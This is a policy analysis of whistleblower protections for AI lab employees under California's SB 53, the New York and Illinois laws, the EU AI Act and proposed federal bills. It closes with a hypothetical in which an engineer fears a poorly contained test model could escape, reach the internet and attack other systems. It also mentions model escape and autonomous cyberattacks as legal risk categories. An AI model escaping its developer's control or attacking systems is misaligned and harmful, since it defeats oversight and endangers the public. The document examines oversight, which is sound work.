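The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places stricter duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

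The law protects two kinds of report. The first is a report that the company has violated SB 53, for example by making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, so breaking it is now a violation. Any employee can report these violations, because California's older whistleblower statute covers reports of illegal conduct.

The second is a report of danger where nobody has broken a law. Only a "covered employee" has this protection, meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property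 damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

1. give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes cyberattacks directed by a person, however large, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. It would also exclude hundreds of deaths that a model caused separately over several months, if no single incident passed the threshold. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

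It is also unclear who is covered. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because unauthorised access to a model counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to loss of property. A narrow reading might cover only part of the safety team. An employee would have to guess which reading a court would adopt, and would find out only after reporting.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of a covered employee unprecedented and says the law lacks a proper set of remedies. The criticism of who is covered is stronger than the criticism of the remedies. Contractors, whom labs often hire to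 attack models in tests, have no protection under SB 53, but an employee who qualifies has useful remedies. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and the company may have to pay her legal fees.

The state's fines for retaliation are low, at up to $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI. Fines for breaking the safety rules can reach $1 million per violation. OpenAI took in $1 million roughly every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

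### Managers, boards and company policies

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. At OpenAI, a rule like this might have brought the two employees' emails about monitoring to the board, if the employees had used the channel and their concern had qualified.

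An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe", which is a higher standard. LawAI notes that she could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under that section if the company punished her.

Boards can overrule managers, but they depend on managers for most of their information. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's safety and security committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The power to delay a release might not have helped before the Hugging Face breach, because the models involved were still in testing.

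AI labs differ in what they promise staff who raise concerns and in how much of their policies they publish. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute found in its mid-2025 safety index that no other leading lab had published a full one. In its 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic offered staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. OpenAI had just abandoned non-disparagement agreements, and Anthropic said in the same policy that it would not use them to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

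OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of a European code of practice, according to METR's comparison of the laws (2026). They promised not to retaliate against employees who take information about systemic risks to the authorities, and to tell workers about their whistleblower policies every year. Meta declined to sign the code. None of these commitments is known to give employees the power to pause work while someone checks a danger they have reported.

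### California's attorney general

The attorney general can receive both kinds of report and can sue over violations of SB 53. But LawAI argues that he has no clear mandate to intervene if no one has broken the law. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from the companies themselves, has no clear power to make them change anything.

SB 53 does not authorize anyone to halt training or a release. Under California's general unfair competition law, a court could still order a company to stop an unlawful practice, but the state would first need to persuade a judge, which is much slower than an inspector's order. The attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI came about four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

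SB 53's designers mainly wanted evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to learn about AI risks before writing further policies, by trusting companies to manage the risks and letting government check what they say. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish aggregate information each year on the reports from covered employees that he has reviewed. These could be the first official figures on whistleblowing at AI labs, though they may be too vague to show whether any report changed a company's conduct.

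### Federal agencies and the Commerce Department's order

SB 53 protects a covered employee who goes to "a federal authority", but does not specify which one. LawAI writes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission can act against deception, but neither has general authority to decide whether a model is safe to train.

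The Commerce Department has shown that another agency can act quickly. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order that June had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government early access to top models, and had said it imposed no licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

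The federal government has the power to stop a release and has used it against a leading lab, but employees have no disclosure route designed to go with that power. A covered employee in California could write to the Commerce Department and keep her protection under SB 53 if the danger passed the law's catastrophic threshold. No AI whistleblower law requires the department to investigate or answer her report. She would also struggle to know what evidence would matter, because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to a November report in The Information.

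Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they are better suited to a public release than to a badly contained test inside a company's own data centre. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, could require Millstone's owner to follow a document that described how the plant should operate.

Lab employees whose company sells to the government may have another federal protection. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points to a law that protects federal contractors' employees who report wrongdoing. The law also mentions substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, but how far it reaches beyond work on a government contract is uncertain. A Senate bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, was on the House floor list on 30 November, Newsroom America reported.

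### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53, but neither takes effect until January 2027. The European rules already apply.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
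| Company must report a serious incident within | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Staff who can safely report a lawful danger | Safety staff, above the catastrophic threshold | Most workers, under an older labour law | Safety staff, above a similar threshold | Protection mainly covers breaches of EU law |

All three states require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

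New York's older law may be more useful to a worried employee than its new one. According to LawAI, the older law protects reports of significant danger to even one person, and it covers contractors. An engineer in a lab's New York office may therefore be better protected today than a colleague in the same job in San Francisco.

Illinois adds places to report, including its emergency management agency and a state workplace hotline. The law's whistleblower duties start in January, a year before the audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also bars retaliation for disclosing a violation in good faith, and it does not specify who must receive the disclosure. METR thinks this might protect disclosures to the press or the public.

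From 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the state can only charge a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for operating without a statement. From 2028, an outside auditor must check annually whether each large developer followed the required procedures, but not whether its models are safe.

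The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Whistleblowers can report to it through an online tool.

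But an employee in San Francisco has little protection if her employer retaliates. According to METR, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive gives enforceable protection only to people whose contracts fall under EU law. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that kept a dangerous model for internal use might therefore argue that the office had no authority over it.

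### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors across the country who report to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or a supervisor. It covers reports of violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger".

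This test has no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues say that courts applying the same standard in older federal law have not required a catastrophe. A danger to ten people might qualify if the employee could describe it well enough.

Gitau and colleagues argue that the words "failure to appropriately respond" require an employee to prove both the danger and the inadequate response. A company could hold a meeting, write a checklist and say it had responded. They want Congress to delete the phrase, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law.

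Under the bill, employees would take retaliation claims to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. That deadline matters because the investigator handling David Lochridge's complaint about OceanGate had not started investigating after 204 days. An employee who won would get her job back and twice the pay she lost. The bill would also prevent companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

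Losing equity may matter more to lab staff than losing pay, but the bill doesn't mention equity. Sayidali and colleagues want it to explicitly define taking back equity as retaliation. Their other main worry is that confidentiality agreements scare people out of reporting. The bill would make such an agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but would not punish a company for writing it. The Securities and Exchange Commission has a rule that lets it penalize companies for agreements that deter reports to the commission, and one case in the 2024 fiscal year led to an $18 million penalty.

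Gitau and colleagues also propose presuming retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report. This could have helped the OpenAI safety executive dismissed within weeks of her objections, if those objections had qualified as a report. Another of their proposals would forbid companies from threatening an employee's immigration status, as Lochridge said OceanGate did to him.

The bill leaves out evaluators who test a lab's models but work for someone else. Similar gaps have excluded whistleblowers before. Gitau and colleagues report that after Congress protected employees of public companies who reported shareholder fraud, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later amended that law.

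None of the AI bills is known to have passed. Grassley's bill went to a Senate committee the day he introduced it and was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). There is no public sign that the amendment has become law.

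The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, includes its own ban on retaliation and a system of independent audits. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, employees could gain federal protection and lose some of California's.

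A Senate draft would address the power to order a stop more directly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted to require companies to take reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Sources told Semafor that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had largely motivated the Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). If so, a resignation that revealed few new facts may help create a regulator with more power than any that existed when he left. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January would have to be reintroduced.

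### A poorly contained model

Suppose an engineer at a California lab builds the systems where the company tests new models. She thinks a model could escape its test environment, reach the internet and break into another company's systems. Her manager says the tests are on a tight schedule. No law or company policy sets out how to contain the model, so no one has broken a rule.

Whether SB 53 protects an employee depends first on her job. The law covers her if she is responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If her job is only to keep the test servers running, the company can argue that the law doesn't cover her.

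She then needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic. The law's list includes an AI escaping control and an autonomous cyberattack, but there must also be a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If she predicts something like the Hugging Face breach, which affected one company's systems and caused no known injuries, she probably doesn't meet that standard. She would have to explain how the same weakness could lead to something much worse, such as an attack on hospitals, which would be easier for a security expert than for most engineers.

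If the employee is covered and acts in good faith, she can use the anonymous channel, but her report might not reach the directors for three months, by which time the test could be over. If she meets the higher standard, she can also go to the attorney general, who could pass her report to the federal government but could not sue without a violation. The EU's AI Office might read her message, though the model is not on the European market.

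Grassley's bill would help her more, if it passed. She could tell a regulator or a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger without estimating whether the damage would reach $1 billion. Her manager's answer about the schedule would be good evidence that the company had failed to respond properly. If he had promised a review next month, the company would have a better defence. But the bill would protect only her job and pay, and wouldn't require anyone to stop the test.

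A small rule change would help her more than a general promise of protection would. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Hugging Face breach had triggered none of the law's disclosure duties. Under OpenAI's proposal, an unmonitored test could become a violation. Any employee could then report it, an inspector could check it, and the attorney general could sue.

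The same logic gives companies a reason to keep their safety frameworks vague. If a company promises in its framework to monitor every test, an employee can report one that it did not monitor, but if it promises only "appropriate safeguards", she again has to argue about what is appropriate.

### Outside experts, reporters and the case for confidentiality

The engineer might learn more from an independent evaluator than from the attorney general, because the evaluator would understand the test. But neither Grassley's bill nor California's statutes would generally protect her for talking to an evaluator or a reporter. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, notes that the companies' September accord with the White House committed them to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days after signing, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in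 a dispute partly about their contact with outside groups.

Companies have good reasons to limit such contact. An accurate description of a security flaw in a test environment could help an attacker exploit it before the company fixes it. Details of a training method may be worth billions to a competitor, and a company cannot recall stolen model weights. California's legislature accepted part of this argument in SB 53, which exempts employees' reports from public records requests because releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

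False alarms are another problem. Even nuclear regulators, after decades of practice, confirm only a minority of the concerns they receive. An AI engineer who sees one part of a system may not know about a safeguard elsewhere. A regulator can discover her mistake privately, but if she takes the concern to a newspaper, people who read the story may never see the correction.

These arguments support choosing the recipient carefully more strongly than they support keeping every concern inside the company. A regulator can protect trade secrets, as the NRC and the FAA routinely do. An employee has more reason to go to the press when the officials she could tell in confidence lack the expertise to understand the problem or the power to act on it. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure only where other reports had failed or would be futile, or where the danger was imminent and serious.

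From 2028, Illinois will require companies to give auditors the material they need, but companies may make them read it on site, restrict copying and require confidentiality agreements. An employee could show her evidence to an outside expert under similar conditions, but no American law yet gives her a right to do so.
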